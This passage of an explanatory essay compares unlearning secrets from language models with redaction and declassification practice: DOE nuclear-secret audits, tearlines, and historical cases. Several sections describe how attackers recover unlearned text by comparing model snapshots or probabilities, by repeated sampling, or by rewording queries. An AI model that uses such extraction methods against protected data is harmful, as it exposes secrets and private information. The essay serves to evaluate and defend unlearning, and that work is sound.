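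The test conditions favored the attacker in two other ways. First, the models had trained on each sample five times, and recovery depends heavily on memorization. With TinyLlama on the news benchmark, recovery was 51% after four rounds of training, 76% after five and 84% after six. If a model trained on a military report only once, much less of it might be recoverable. Second, the researchers removed samples in small batches. When they removed 128 at once from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, recovery fell to between 71% and 74%. A real cleanup might cover many thousands of documents, and the study didn't test batches that large.

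### Attempts to blur the difference

The obvious defenses had mixed results. The attack still recovered 95% of the news samples when the edited Llama 2 weights were stored at 4-bit precision. Deleting half of the weights cut the average overlap between the removed and rebuilt text from 0.96 to 0.64, but it also undid the unlearning by making the removed text much more familiar to the model again.

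Adding random noise during unlearning worked better. At the highest setting, overlap on TinyLlama fell from 0.88 to 0.41, because every row in the model's word table had changed and the attacker could no longer tell which changes mattered. The noise also weakened the unlearning, but perplexity on the removed text fell only from 20.2 to 16.3. That seems acceptable for halving the overlap, provided the noise doesn't damage the rest of the model, though *TRACE* treats it as a serious drawback.

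Retraining from scratch without the removed samples was the most effective method. In a comparison with four rounds of training, the attack fully recovered 5% of the samples after retraining, against 51% after NPO. The attacker still has the old model, which was trained on every sample, and can sometimes extract a sample from it directly, so the 5% doesn't mean that the new model retained anything.

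The main objection to applying these results to classified models is that the snapshot from before unlearning would itself be classified, and anyone who stole it would already have a model that contains the secrets. Comparing the two versions would still show the thief which of the many things in the old model somebody wanted to remove. But the theft itself would do the greater harm, and no unlearning method could have prevented it.

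The attack is more relevant to insiders. *TRACE* mentions engineers, platform operators and auditors, who may have legitimate access to both versions. The attack also works for users who can't see the weights but can get exact word probabilities from both models. On TinyLlama, recovery was 55% with the probabilities and 76% with the weights. If the Pentagon replaced a shared model with a cleaned one but left both running for a while, staff without clearance for the removed material might be able to make the same comparison.

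An outsider could get a suitable before-and-after pair if a company released a cleaned model, discovered that it still contained a secret, and released a corrected version. Anyone who had downloaded both could compare them to look for what changed, as Soviet readers could with the two editions of the Smyth Report. The company would have to choose between leaving the secret in a public model, where few people might think to ask for it, and publishing a fix that helps others find it. The archivists with the Pentagon Papers had an easier choice, because their eleven words had been public for 40 years.

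The developer could hide the correction among other changes, for example by training the model on more text before the second release. In the tests, more extra text made the attack harder, but the attack still did better than the control.

### What the public base model can reveal

An outsider is much more likely to have the public base model that the secret copy started from. Morris and colleagues showed that the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version can help an outsider pick out text similar to the fine-tuning data from a public collection.

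In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a difference also reveals the subject of the training. They gave both models 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to that subject. At each text's first five word fragments, they subtracted the base model's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the results. They used existing tools to turn these averages into words.

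One model had been trained on false facts about baking cakes. The difference on unrelated text produced words such as "culinary". When the researchers amplified this difference, added it to the model's hidden states and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote something like a baking manual. The training had apparently pushed the model slightly toward cakes whatever it was reading.

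They then had GPT-5 investigate 33 fine-tuned models, with up to five questions to each pair. Another model graded its conclusions from 1 to 5. With the differences to study, GPT-5 identified at least the broad nature of the training for 91% of the models and received a grade of 4 or 5, which usually required specific details, for 30%. Without the differences, those figures were 39% and 1%, even with 50 questions instead of five.

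So the comparison was much better at finding the subject than the particular facts. For a military copy, the subject alone could be sensitive. An outsider who learned that a model had trained heavily on one country's air defenses would know something about the Pentagon's interests, even without recovering any text from the reports. The outsider might not need the exact version the military copy was trained from, since the detective did about as well on ten of the models when the comparison used a version from before their chat training.

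These traces depend on narrow training, though. When Minder and colleagues mixed in one unrelated document for every ten on the subject, the traces shrank considerably. With equal amounts, the detective on average identified no more than the subject. General training for chat left little or no trace, and training on a broad professional field fell between chat and narrow training. Surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would probably be closer to a professional field than to 40,000 documents about cake. Mixing in other text also made the three models tested worse at learning the false facts, one much more than the others, so a contractor might have to give up some accuracy to hide the subject.

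Neither study tested the case that matters most for a public release, in which a model learns secrets, unlearns them, and then goes to people who have only the base model. For each weight, the difference they can see is

final − base = change from training + change from unlearning

If training moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.80 and unlearning brings it back to 0.55, the outsider sees a change of only 0.05. The difference would be zero if unlearning exactly reversed the training, but it rarely does. The difference also includes changes from any learning that was meant to be kept.

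The clues that worked well with two snapshots would probably be weaker here. The list of changed words would cover the vocabulary of the whole military collection, not just the secret part. The base model never learned the secret either, so the removed sentence wouldn't stand out in the comparison.

A removed secret might also stand out because the model gives it a different probability than a model that never learned it would. Suppose the base model gives "Biscuit" a 2% chance of being the Tarnwick cat's name, and the trained copy gives it 99%. If unlearning lowers that to 0.01%, the name is suspiciously unlikely for a model that supposedly never heard of the cat, while at 10% it is still suspiciously likely. To avoid notice, the engineer has to bring the figure close to 2%, and match the base model this closely for every secret and every wording. The engineer can check the base model's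 figure, but it is only an approximate target, because the permitted part of the military training could also change the probability.

Researchers could use invented secrets to test whether unlearning leaves traces that an outsider can detect. They could train an open model on a large mixed dataset that includes the secrets, unlearn them, and give one group of attackers the base model and the cleaned one. A second group would get the base model and a model trained on the same dataset without the secrets. If the first group found more of the secrets than the second, the unlearning would have left detectable traces.

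## How often reviewers miss classified nuclear information

Redaction failures make the news only when somebody finds and discloses them. Correct redactions go unreported, and a foreign intelligence service that finds a mistake has good reason to keep quiet. The famous cases therefore show how redactions fail but not how often. Research on unlearning probably has a similar bias, since a successful attack makes a better paper than a failed one.

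Measuring how often reviewers miss classified information requires rechecking a known number of released pages and counting the mistakes. The US Energy Department began doing this in 1999, when it searched for nuclear secrets in records that other agencies had already declassified.

### The law of 1998

An executive order that took effect in October 1995 made historically valuable government records public once they were 25 years old, with some exceptions. Agencies did not have to read every record first. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees the classification system. Its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) explains that agencies were supposed to concentrate on risky files, and that the policy accepted some mistakes from the start.

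The order did not apply to RD or FRD, which have their own rules under the Atomic Energy Act, but these secrets were often in the same boxes as everything else. In 1997 the Energy Department surveyed an Air Force collection to see how risky it was to declassify whole collections at once, and found both kinds of nuclear information in it. The Department of Energy's *Fifteenth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2004) credits this survey with helping to bring about a new law. Allegations of Chinese nuclear espionage also played a part, according to Burr (2006), in *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?*

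The law, usually called the Kyl-Lott amendment, took effect on October 17, 1998. The *Special Historical Records Review Plan (Supplement)* (2000) describes how agencies had to carry it out. They sorted their records by file series, which is a set of documents that an office kept together, and treated each series in one of three ways:

- If an official certified in writing that a series was "highly unlikely" to contain RD or FRD, the agency could use its ordinary procedures.
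- If a series was likely to contain them, a specialist had to read every page. Specialists took a five-day course and had to pass an exam.
- If nobody could tell, an ordinary reviewer who had attended a half-day seminar read every page. As soon as this reviewer found anything nuclear, the series went to a specialist.

It wasn't always obvious which agencies had nuclear secrets. According to the plan, the Department of Agriculture tested plants and animal products for radioactive residue during weapons tests, and the FBI investigated atomic spies.

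The Energy Department and the National Archives together sorted the records that were already open to the public. Energy Department staff then checked every series that nobody had certified as safe, and the archives withdrew any document found to contain a nuclear secret. The collections stayed open during this process, so visitors could still read secrets in documents the staff hadn't yet checked. Records that an agency had declassified but not yet put on the shelves had to wait for review. A historian who needed one could ask for a faster review, but the department limited these reviews to about 1,000 pages a week.

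### What the second reviewers found

The first count came out in August 1999. The Department of Energy's *Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999) states that auditors had checked about 948,000 pages and found documents totaling about 14,890 pages that agencies had released by mistake. In its cover letter to the Senate, the Department of Energy (1999) added that its staff had stopped about 2,250 more documents before they reached the public. It had also increased the number of auditors from 15 to 44 in less than a year.

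Dividing 14,890 by 948,000 gives 1.6%, but that overstates the share of pages that contained secrets, because the report counts every page of a document even if only one was secret. For example, the Department of Energy's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007) covers 515 documents with 9,191 pages, of which only 1,193 contained RD or FRD.

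By August 2006 the department had reviewed 204 million pages, according to figures that Burr obtained from its staff. It had found 2,766 documents with nuclear secrets on 6,640 pages. The overall rate is

204,000,000 pages / 2,766 documents ≈ 74,000 pages per document

Like the error rate that the Justice Department claimed for the Epstein files, this figure doesn't show what share of the secrets the first reviewers missed.

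The average also conceals large differences between audits:

| Department of Energy report | Pages examined | Documents with nuclear secrets | Pages per document found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | about 2 million | 47 | 43,000 |
| Twelfth | about 1.28 million | 489 | 2,600 |
| Fifteenth | 1,364,920 | 315 | 4,300 |
| Nineteenth | 150,960 | 59 | 2,600 |
| Twenty-first | 2,591,400 | 9 | 288,000 |
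| Twenty-fifth | 4,031,160 | 515 | 7,800 |

The highest rate in the table is more than 100 times the lowest. The department chose file series according to how likely they were to contain nuclear information, so the audits were not random samples. Some kinds of records had far more nuclear information than others. The twenty-first report covered microfilm from the Navy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and NASA, while all the finds in the twenty-fifth came from State Department and Army files.

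The Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) called the nine microfilm pages "a vanishingly small error rate" and the lowest the department had ever reported. The next report, out two months later, listed another 736 pages with nuclear secrets among some 465,000, according to Aftergood's *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (2006). That is one page in about 630, or roughly 450 times the microfilm rate, so a low count in one collection was a poor guide to the next.

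The total number of pages is uncertain. In April 2006 the Information Security Oversight Office put the department's re-review at "over 35 million pages", but Burr's figure four months later was 204 million. The larger number may include boxes that staff only surveyed, though neither source explains the difference. If the 2,766 documents came from 35 million pages, the rate would be one document in about 12,700 pages, almost six times the rate for 204 million.

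The counts also leave out any secrets that the second reviewers missed. If the 315 secret documents they found in the fifteenth report's collections were 80% of the total, for example, the total would be about 394.

### Did training help?

The fifteenth report also says that, during the same quarter, the department checked 1,660,680 pages that agencies had recently declassified but not yet released. It found three documents with nuclear secrets, or one for about every 550,000 pages. The rate in the older records, which agencies had declassified between 1995 and 1999, was almost 130 times as high, at one for about every 4,300 pages.

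The Department of Energy credits its training for the improvement. By then it had taught 2,106 people from other agencies to recognize RD and FRD, including 241 from the Army and 151 from the National Archives.

The difference is too large to be luck. If the mistakes occur independently, finding three in 1.66 million pages is consistent with a true rate between about one in 190,000 and one in 2.7 million. Even the highest rate in that range is far below the old one. But besides the training, agencies now had to read many series page by page, and their reviewers knew that somebody would check the work. The two sets of records were also different. Of the 23 newly declassified collections, 21 had no mistakes, and some of those may have contained few nuclear secrets. A fair test of the training would have given the same boxes to trained and untrained reviewers.

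### Wrong labels on the originals

The department's main explanation for the mistakes is that many of the documents had the wrong classification marks, or none. This was true of 288 of the 315 documents in the fifteenth report, 307 of the 515 in the twenty-fifth, and all nine microfilm records. A reviewer who saw "Secret" on a 1955 memo, without the extra label for RD, could easily treat it as an ordinary military secret whose classification had expired.

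The department says only that the labels "may have contributed". This caution is justified because the department counts many kinds of fault, including a mistake on a cover sheet or in the instructions for lowering the classification later, and doesn't compare these documents with ones that reviewers handled correctly. If most old nuclear documents have faulty labels, a rate of 91% among the missed ones would be unsurprising.

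Agencies also declassified nuclear documents that were properly marked, and four of the five groups of records in the 1999 report contained some. In one Army series from 1965, only 20 of the 137 documents that reviewers missed had labeling faults. The reviewers apparently either didn't read the labels on the other 117 or didn't know what they meant.

A label also failed to prevent a release in May 2009, when the Government Printing Office posted a 266-page list of US civilian nuclear sites on its website. Federal agencies had prepared the list for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and President Obama had sent it to Congress. It was sensitive but unclassified, so the Energy Department's counts don't include it. *Managing Sensitive Information*, a report by Congress's investigative agency (Government Accountability Office, 2009), examined the release. The list had a confidentiality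 label from the IAEA's system, which has no legal force in the United States, and nobody had added an American one. Several agencies shared the blame, although officials told the investigators that the release did not appear to have damaged national security.

Faulty labels would also affect the most reliable way to remove secrets from a model, which is to retrain it without the secret documents. The contractor has to know which documents to leave out. If a filter removed everything labeled RD or FRD, a secret document with the wrong label would stay in the training data. The retrained model could then contain the secret, and a test that used this model as its example of a clean one would not reveal the problem.

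### One known case of use

The 1999 report found only one case with "compelling evidence" that someone had obtained and used the released information. In that case, a researcher had used information about US nuclear weapons deployed in a foreign country in the early 1950s. The information was Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) and had nothing to do with how to build a weapon.

This is weak evidence that the releases did little harm. Historians usually cite the documents they use, so such a case can come to light. A foreign agent who copied a page in the reading room would have left almost no trace, and the page could have been there for years before anyone checked.

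The Department of Energy argues that old secrets still matter. Early weapon designs are often simpler than modern ones, so a country or group trying to build its first weapon might find them more useful. An official document can also confirm what a foreign intelligence service has learned from a less reliable source. When documents reveal where nuclear weapons were deployed abroad, the department worries mostly about embarrassing the countries that allowed them.

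About 65% of the secret pages found by August 2006 were Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) and 35% were Restricted Data (RD). Burr accepts that weapon design information is "legitimately secret". He is much less convinced that the FRD is, and suspects that many of those pages only recorded where the United States had kept its weapons during the Cold War.

### The cost of avoiding every mistake

The re-review had cost the Energy Department $21.7 million by August 2006. That is only about 11 cents per page examined (Burr gives 9), but about $7,800 per document found to contain secrets and $3,300 per secret page. Other agencies had expenses too, and the 2000 plan estimated that the Defense Department would need another $2.4 million a year.

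$3,300 would be little to spend on a page that could help somebody build a bomb, but a lot for a page about American missiles in Italy in 1961. Aftergood, who followed the program for the Federation of American Scientists, thought Congress had ordered the search without first asking how much of the classified material deserved protection. In a 2001 comment that Burr quotes, he called the process "inordinately expensive and time-consuming". By 2006 the Federation was arguing that the department was trying to avoid all risk, however old or harmless the information, while historians lost access to records.

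Reviewers who fear a mistake may also hide things that were never secret. Burr found that the Pentagon was blacking out how many missiles the US had in the 1960s and 1970s, including 1,000 Minuteman and 54 Titan II missiles. Four secretaries of defense had published such figures at the time. Reviewers also censored charts from Defense Secretary Melvin Laird's public 1971 report to Congress. The Pentagon released the charts again in September 2006 after an appeal. It also withheld details of its nuclear arrangements with Canada, although the Canadian government had declassified its side of them.

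The best count of mistakes in this direction comes from a 2006 audit by the Information Security Oversight Office. The audit examined ten efforts that had removed at least 25,315 records from the public shelves at the National Archives since 1999. It left out Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, so its results don't apply directly to the nuclear information the Energy Department found, but the work was similar.

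Of the 1,353 records the auditors sampled, 64% still met the standards for classification, 24% clearly should not have been withdrawn, and 12% were questionable. If the sample was representative, agencies had wrongly removed about 6,000 records, not counting the questionable ones. The share of justified withdrawals ranged from 50% to 98% across the withdrawal efforts. The CIA marked some records secret that had never been classified, often 50 years later, just because a CIA official's name was on the list of recipients.

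A mix-up between a reviewer and the archives over 55 boxes of State Department intelligence files led staff to release some records they meant to withhold, and to withhold others they meant to release. The CIA eventually had 3,147 records withdrawn. When it reviewed the first half of them, it proposed to release 32% in full and withhold less than 1% in full. It still withdrew them all, along with a similar number of unclassified records, to disguise what it was protecting.

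This was a reasonable answer to the problem with the Smyth Report, where removing one sentence made that sentence stand out. An engineer could do the same with a model by making it unlearn harmless facts along with the secret ones. But each decoy would remove some useful knowledge from the model, on top of the damage unlearning already does to knowledge the model is supposed to keep.

### How much 300 clean answers prove

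A tester who wants an error rate for a model can ask it questions and count how many answers reveal the secret. Often there will be no leaks at all, but this doesn't prove that the leak rate is zero. Suppose each question has the same chance p of producing a leak. The chance that n independent questions all produce clean answers is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest leak rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test, set this equal to 5% and take logarithms:

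n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

When a test finds no leaks, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on the leak rate at three divided by the number of answers tested. After 300 clean answers, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. After a million, it is three in a million. If the true rate were higher than the limit, a test would find no leaks less than 5% of the time.

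A rate of three leaks per million answers may still be too high for a model with many users. If people sent it 10 million similar questions a day, it could leak up to 30 times a day. The overall rate for documents in the archives is one in 74,000. To show that a model leaks no more often than that, a tester would need about 222,000 answers without a leak.

The questions must also be independent. Suppose the tester writes 30 questions about the Tarnwick library cat and rewords each one ten times. If the model always treats the ten wordings alike, the test contains only 30 independent questions, so the limit is 3/30, or 10%.

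### Pages can be counted, but prompts cannot

The rule of three applies to the collection the tester sampled from. An archivist can number a million pages, check a random sample and estimate the error rate for them all. If the estimate isn't good enough, the archivist can have somebody read every page.

Nobody can make such a list of the prompts that people might give a model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, the number of possible prompts that are just 20 fragments long is

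100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

Most possible prompts are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too numerous to test, and longer prompts add many more. A tester can instead sample questions from ordinary users, but the result then applies only to ordinary users, and only while they keep asking the same kinds of questions.

Someone looking for a secret will choose their questions deliberately. Suppose the edited Tarnwick model reveals the cat's name only when asked in Portuguese, and one in 10,000 ordinary questions asks for it that way. A test with 300 random ordinary questions would find no leaks about 97% of the time. The tester would then report that the leak rate was probably below 1%, which is correct because the actual rate is 0.01%. But anyone who asked for the name in Portuguese would get "Biscuit" on the first attempt.

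The archives have a milder version of this problem. A foreign service looking for nuclear secrets would start with Army and State Department files from the 1950s and 1960s rather than pull boxes at random. In those files, the rate of missed documents could be closer to one in a few thousand pages than one in 74,000. But a reviewer can use the same catalog to find those boxes and read them first, while someone testing a model has to guess which approaches an attacker will think of, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

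### Asking the same question 64 times

A model can give different answers to the same question, unlike a printed page, whose text is fixed, because the software usually picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. A tester might get "I don't know" and the next user might get "Biscuit".

If the chance of a leak is p each time, the chance of at least one leak in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

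If each answer has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, 64 attempts produce at least one leak about 47% of the time, and 300 attempts do so about 95% of the time. By the rule of three, a test of 300 answers with no leaks can't rule out a leak rate slightly below 1%, so an attacker who asks 300 times could still be very likely to succeed.

Leak@k measures how much removed information a model still reveals. The tester samples several answers to each question, scores how much of that information each one contains, and estimates the average highest score among k answers. When k is 1, this is the usual average score for a single random answer. Higher values of k show how much a user could get by asking repeatedly.

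With k at 64, every model that Reisizadeh and colleagues edited still leaked most of what the original did about the news.

The measure can overstate an attacker's chances. Taking the best of 64 answers counts lucky guesses as successes, and even a model that had never read the news would get some right. The tester also knows the correct answer and can pick it out, whereas a real attacker may not know which of the 64 to believe. The attacker can count how often each answer appears, but that may not help if unlearning has made the true answer rarer than the false ones. This matters much less for a secret that can be checked, such as a password or the location of a building, because the attacker can test each candidate.

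A developer that runs the model on its own computers can limit how often a user repeats a question or make the software always choose the most likely word. Neither measure works once the weights are public, because users control the software and can sample as many answers as they like.

### Taking back a reel of film and taking back a model

About eight of the nine nuclear records that the Energy Department found in 2006 were on seven reels of microfilm, and the rest were on a glass projection slide. Each reel held the equivalent of 2,100 pages of text. According to the department, the National Archives withdrew the slide and all seven reels. Researchers lost access to about 14,700 pages, nearly all of which contained no nuclear secret.

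The withdrawal was a crude remedy, and it came eight to ten years after the archives made the records public between 1996 and 1998. Anyone who had copied a page in that time still had it, but people who hadn't seen the reels could no longer view them at the archives. The secret had mostly stayed in one building, on film that few people would have requested, so withdrawing the reels could still prevent most of the possible harm.

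This kind of recall is close to useless for downloaded weights, because anyone who kept a copy can upload the model somewhere else. Users may also have compressed the model, trained it further or merged it with another, and the resulting models can still contain the secret while going by different names. Unlike a researcher with one reel of film, each of these users has everything the model learned and can search it in private for years.

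How soon a mistake is found matters more for the same reason. The archives could correct a mistake after a decade and still protect most of the secret, but a developer who finds a leak a week after releasing the weights may already be too late. Everyone with a copy would also learn from a public recall that it contains something worth looking for. The Information Security Oversight Office noticed a similar effect with paper records, where withdrawing a document could increase the damage by drawing attention to it.

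A developer that keeps the weights and offers the model only over the internet is in a better position than the archives, because it can replace the model for everyone at once and may be able to tell from its logs who asked about the secret and what answers they got. The Pentagon would have the same control over a model on its own classified networks, provided nobody had copied the weights.

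## Writing a releasable version instead of editing the secret one

Someone editing a secret document has to find everything to remove, and the Energy Department's counts show that reviewers miss some of it. Intelligence agencies often avoid this problem by writing a tearline, a version that gives a report's substance without its sources or methods. The name comes from paper reports, where this text was separate from the more secret part so that somebody could tear it off and pass it on.

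### The rules for tearlines

According to *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents* (Aftergood, 2012), Congress told the president in 2004 to make agencies share information in its "most shareable form" and gave tearlines as an example. The detailed rules are in *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a September 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

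The agency that wrote the original report also writes the tearline. It must include one in any report that contains threat information and is marked ORCON, which gives the originating agency control over who else may receive the report. The president's daily brief, National Intelligence Estimates and a few other products are exempt, but other agencies can still request a tearline for them. The originating agency generally has seven days to answer a routine request, and 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The requesting agency can suggest wording, subject to the originating agency's approval. If the originating agency refuses a request, it must give a reason, and the dispute can go up to the Director of National Intelligence.

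A tearline must not identify sensitive sources, methods or other operational details. The directive also lists eight kinds of information that an agency may leave out, including covert action, counterintelligence and material that a foreign government supplied with restrictions. The list also includes sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that needs special handling because of how agencies got it. The content of an intercepted call can fall into this category, so an agency that does not want to share it can probably find a ground for withholding it.

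Whatever the tearline includes must agree with the original. A companion directive, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, extends this requirement to confidence levels and statements of probability. If the secret report says an attack is likely, the sanitized version can't say it is certain. For unevaluated reports of threats inside the United States, the tearline must also describe the source's credibility as "undetermined" or "potentially credible".

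Under the companion directive, analysts should think about their readers before they publish, since that helps determine which sources to use. When two reports of similar credibility contain similar information, analysts should use the one with the lower classification, so in the best case the shareable text doesn't depend on the secret source.

The tearline directive doesn't require anyone outside the originating agency to compare each tearline with the original, or to test what a hostile reader could infer from the tearline. For some terrorism reports, the National Counterterrorism Center can bring several agencies together to agree on the wording. Otherwise the check is mostly up to the originating agency, which knows best what would expose its source but also has the most reason to share too little.

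### One paragraph in three versions

Suppose an agency has intercepted a phone call by an officer in an invented militia, the Northern Brigade.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Secret original | On May 3 an intercepted call from Colonel Varga to his brother showed that the Northern Brigade will move 40 fuel trucks to the port of Velm on the night of May 9. We judge with moderate confidence that it will attack the port within two weeks of the move. |
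| Redacted | On May 3 ██████████████████████████████ showed that the Northern Brigade will move 40 fuel trucks to the port of Velm on the night of May 9. We judge with moderate confidence that it will attack the port within two weeks of the move. |
| Tearline | The Northern Brigade plans to move fuel to the port of Velm in the second week of May. We judge with moderate confidence that it will attack the port within two weeks of the move. |

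The redacted version hides the call but leaves its date and a gap that readers can measure. The tearline has neither, and it also leaves out the number of trucks and the exact night, which the redacted version kept because those details don't mention a source.

Those details can still point to a source. Suppose 200 members of the brigade know that fuel is going to Velm that week, but only five know the number of trucks and the night. If the redacted version leaks, the brigade has five suspects and can ask which of them talked to somebody on May 3. A leaked tearline would leave it with 200 suspects and no date to ask about.

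The harbor police in Velm would much rather have the exact night. They also can't tell whether the agency knew only "the second week of May" or the writer made the date vague on purpose, whereas a black box would show them where something was missing.

### Summaries in court and in Canadian reports

Courts have a similar problem when a defendant is entitled to classified evidence. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, prosecutors can ask the judge to let them hand over a summary instead, or a statement admitting the facts that the evidence would tend to prove. According to the standard Klein quotes, the summary must give the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the secret material would.

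Suppose prosecutors charge a dealer with selling the Northern Brigade fuel for 40 trucks, and the dealer says he sold enough for only 10. A summary that read "the brigade planned to move fuel" would be accurate but nearly useless to him. The judge can read the original, see that the number matters and reject the summary. If the government still refuses to disclose the evidence at trial, the judge can dismiss the charges. Prosecutors therefore have good reason to write an adequate summary, but the tearline rules put no similar pressure on an agency.

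The defendant still has to trust the judge's comparison. The judge may hear the government's request without the defense present, and may not realize that a dull detail, such as the time of a phone call, would support an alibi.

Canada's intelligence oversight bodies put summaries directly into their public reports. Klein gives an example from the 2022 annual report of the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which found that Canada's signals intelligence agency had no policies "to govern its participation in [*specific activity*]". The words in brackets replace a more precise description. Readers can see where the text was changed and roughly what kind of thing is hidden, but they can't infer the length of the missing text from the length of the brackets.

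A committee of Canadian parliamentarians uses the same method where cutting a passage would make a report hard to read. It marks the start and end of each summary with brackets and three asterisks. The method only works for new reports, because readers of a historical document expect its original words. Klein wants the court or oversight body that wrote the report to write the summaries too, and the agency to check only that they contain no secrets. Otherwise the agency under criticism could soften the criticism while claiming to protect a secret.

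All these methods prevent readers from checking the new text against the original. Someone with a redacted page can trust that the visible words are original, even if the selection is misleading, as in the CIA's report on El Salvador. A summary could turn "repeatedly broke the law" into "had some compliance difficulties", and no reader without access to the original could show that it was wrong. Klein considers replacing whole documents with summaries and expects that people would distrust the summaries and demand more. He is probably right, though such a summary might satisfy a police chief who only needs to know which port to guard.

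### No public error rate for tearlines

No inspector general or other official body seems to have published figures on how often tearlines reveal their sources or how often they misstate the original.

The closest count covers requests to lower the classification of intelligence products. The *2010 Report on the Interagency Threat Assessment and Coordination Group (ITACG)*, by the Program Manager of the Information Sharing Environment, describes a team that helped federal agencies share intelligence with state, local and tribal authorities. In one year, the team asked agencies to lower the classification of 74 products. Agencies agreed to 58, refused 10 to protect sources and had not yet decided on the other six. They granted about 85% of the requests they decided.

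Those numbers show that agencies could often share more than they first did. They don't show whether any of the 58 products exposed a source, or how many were released as tearlines. Even if a check of all 58 had found no leaks, the rule of three would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the leak rate at about 5%.

The *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), compiled by the intelligence agencies' own inspector general (IC OIG), came closer to testing quality. Inspectors general from several departments examined how agencies shared warnings about cyberattacks in 2023 and 2024, and found that the agencies had properly classified the warnings they shared. The inspectors relied on interviews and, where they thought it necessary, tests on examples. The report gives no error rate and doesn't discuss tearlines.

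It does contain a complaint from the Treasury that other agencies often shared declassified cyber information without any context. For instance, a warning about a suspicious internet address is hard to use if it omits who used the address or when. So a releasable version can fully protect its source and still be of little use to the person who receives it.

An earlier joint report by IC OIG relied mostly on agencies' own answers about 2016. ODNI answered that its sharing of cyber information had not led to any compromise, which is reassuring only if someone would have noticed one. When an informant goes silent or an enemy changes its codes, an agency may never learn which document revealed the secret, and if it does, it will probably classify the finding.

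Most tearlines also stay inside government. Aftergood points out that the 2012 directive doesn't explicitly cover sharing with the public. A method that works for police officers who have agreed to protect the text may not have been tested against foreign analysts who can study it for years.

### The Zimmermann telegram

Careful wording doesn't help if the substance reveals the source. Britain faced this problem in early 1917, when its codebreakers read a message from Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign secretary. He offered Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the First World War, with German support for taking back Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

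Britain wanted the Americans to know about the message, but Germany had sent it to its Washington embassy over an American diplomatic line that passed through Britain. To explain how it had got the text, Britain would have had to admit that it could read German codes and that it was reading the traffic on its future ally's line.

Admiral Reginald Hall, the head of British naval intelligence, found another copy. The German embassy had forwarded the message to Mexico City by commercial telegraph, and a British agent there obtained that version. It was in an older code, which the British could read more completely. It also differed from the Berlin version in details such as the date, so German officials who compared the published text with their files would suspect a leak in the Americas.

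The Americans then got their own copy from the telegraph company in Washington, and an American diplomat in London decoded it with British help. The US government could therefore say, more or less truthfully, that Americans had obtained and decoded the message. Newspapers printed it on March 1, and Zimmermann confirmed two days later that it was real. German officials looked for a traitor or a stolen copy and kept using codes that Britain could read.

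Hall found a less sensitive source for the same facts, as the modern rule about similar reports recommends. He could do this only because a second copy existed. He also went further than today's rule, because the differences between the copies gave the Germans a false explanation of how the message had leaked. Newspaper readers got an accurate message with a misleading account of where it came from, and they had no way to tell.

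### The Soviet telegrams of 1927

Ten years later the British government made the opposite choice. In May 1927 police raided the London offices of Arcos, a Soviet trading company, to look for evidence of espionage. The government wanted to break off relations with Moscow, but the police didn't find enough to justify it. Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin therefore read from secret Soviet telegrams in Parliament, and the government published several of them.

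Anyone in Moscow could compare the published words with the telegrams on file and correctly infer that Britain was reading the ciphers. The Soviet government switched its important messages to one-time pads, which scramble each message with a random key as long as the message. Nobody can break this cipher if the key stays secret and is never reused. For years afterward, British codebreakers could read almost none of Moscow's high-level diplomatic messages.

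A paraphrase would have protected the codebreakers better, since it wouldn't have matched the files word for word, but it might not have been safe enough. If only the Soviet mission and Moscow knew about an exchange, they would have learned from even a loose account of it that one end or the line between them was insecure. The government quoted the telegrams because it wanted people to believe it, and a paraphrase from an unnamed source would have persuaded fewer of them.

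The weak point of a tearline is that a fact very few people know narrows the search for whoever revealed it, even if the writer removes every mention of an intercept. In the Velm example, the tearline works because 200 people know about the fuel. If Colonel Varga had told only his brother, no version of the warning would have been safe.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also make a new model instead of editing the one that contains the secret. The most direct way is to remove the secret from the training data and train on what remains. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text about biological threats.

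The researchers built a two-stage filter. A program first searched each document for listed technical terms and let through those with few or none. A small language model then screened the rest and selected which to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, with and without filtering, and compared how they answered questions used as a proxy test of dangerous knowledge.

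The filtered models did little better than chance on those questions, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also held up well against retraining on text about biological threats, for as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments). The unlearning and safety methods in the comparison withstood less than a tenth as much. In the tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, 75 steps restored a good deal of the removed news, although the two studies used different material and scores.

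The likely reason is that retraining an unlearned model can restore knowledge still in its weights, while a filtered model has to learn the subject for the first time. Someone with enough text and time can still teach it. Filtering may protect a classified fact even better than the experiment suggests, because the attackers in the experiment had relevant text to train on, and an outsider usually wouldn't have the secret reports.

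The filtered models could still use information that a user gave them or that they found with a search tool. This would often be an advantage for the Pentagon, since a cleared user could give a model a secret document for one task without adding the secret to its weights.

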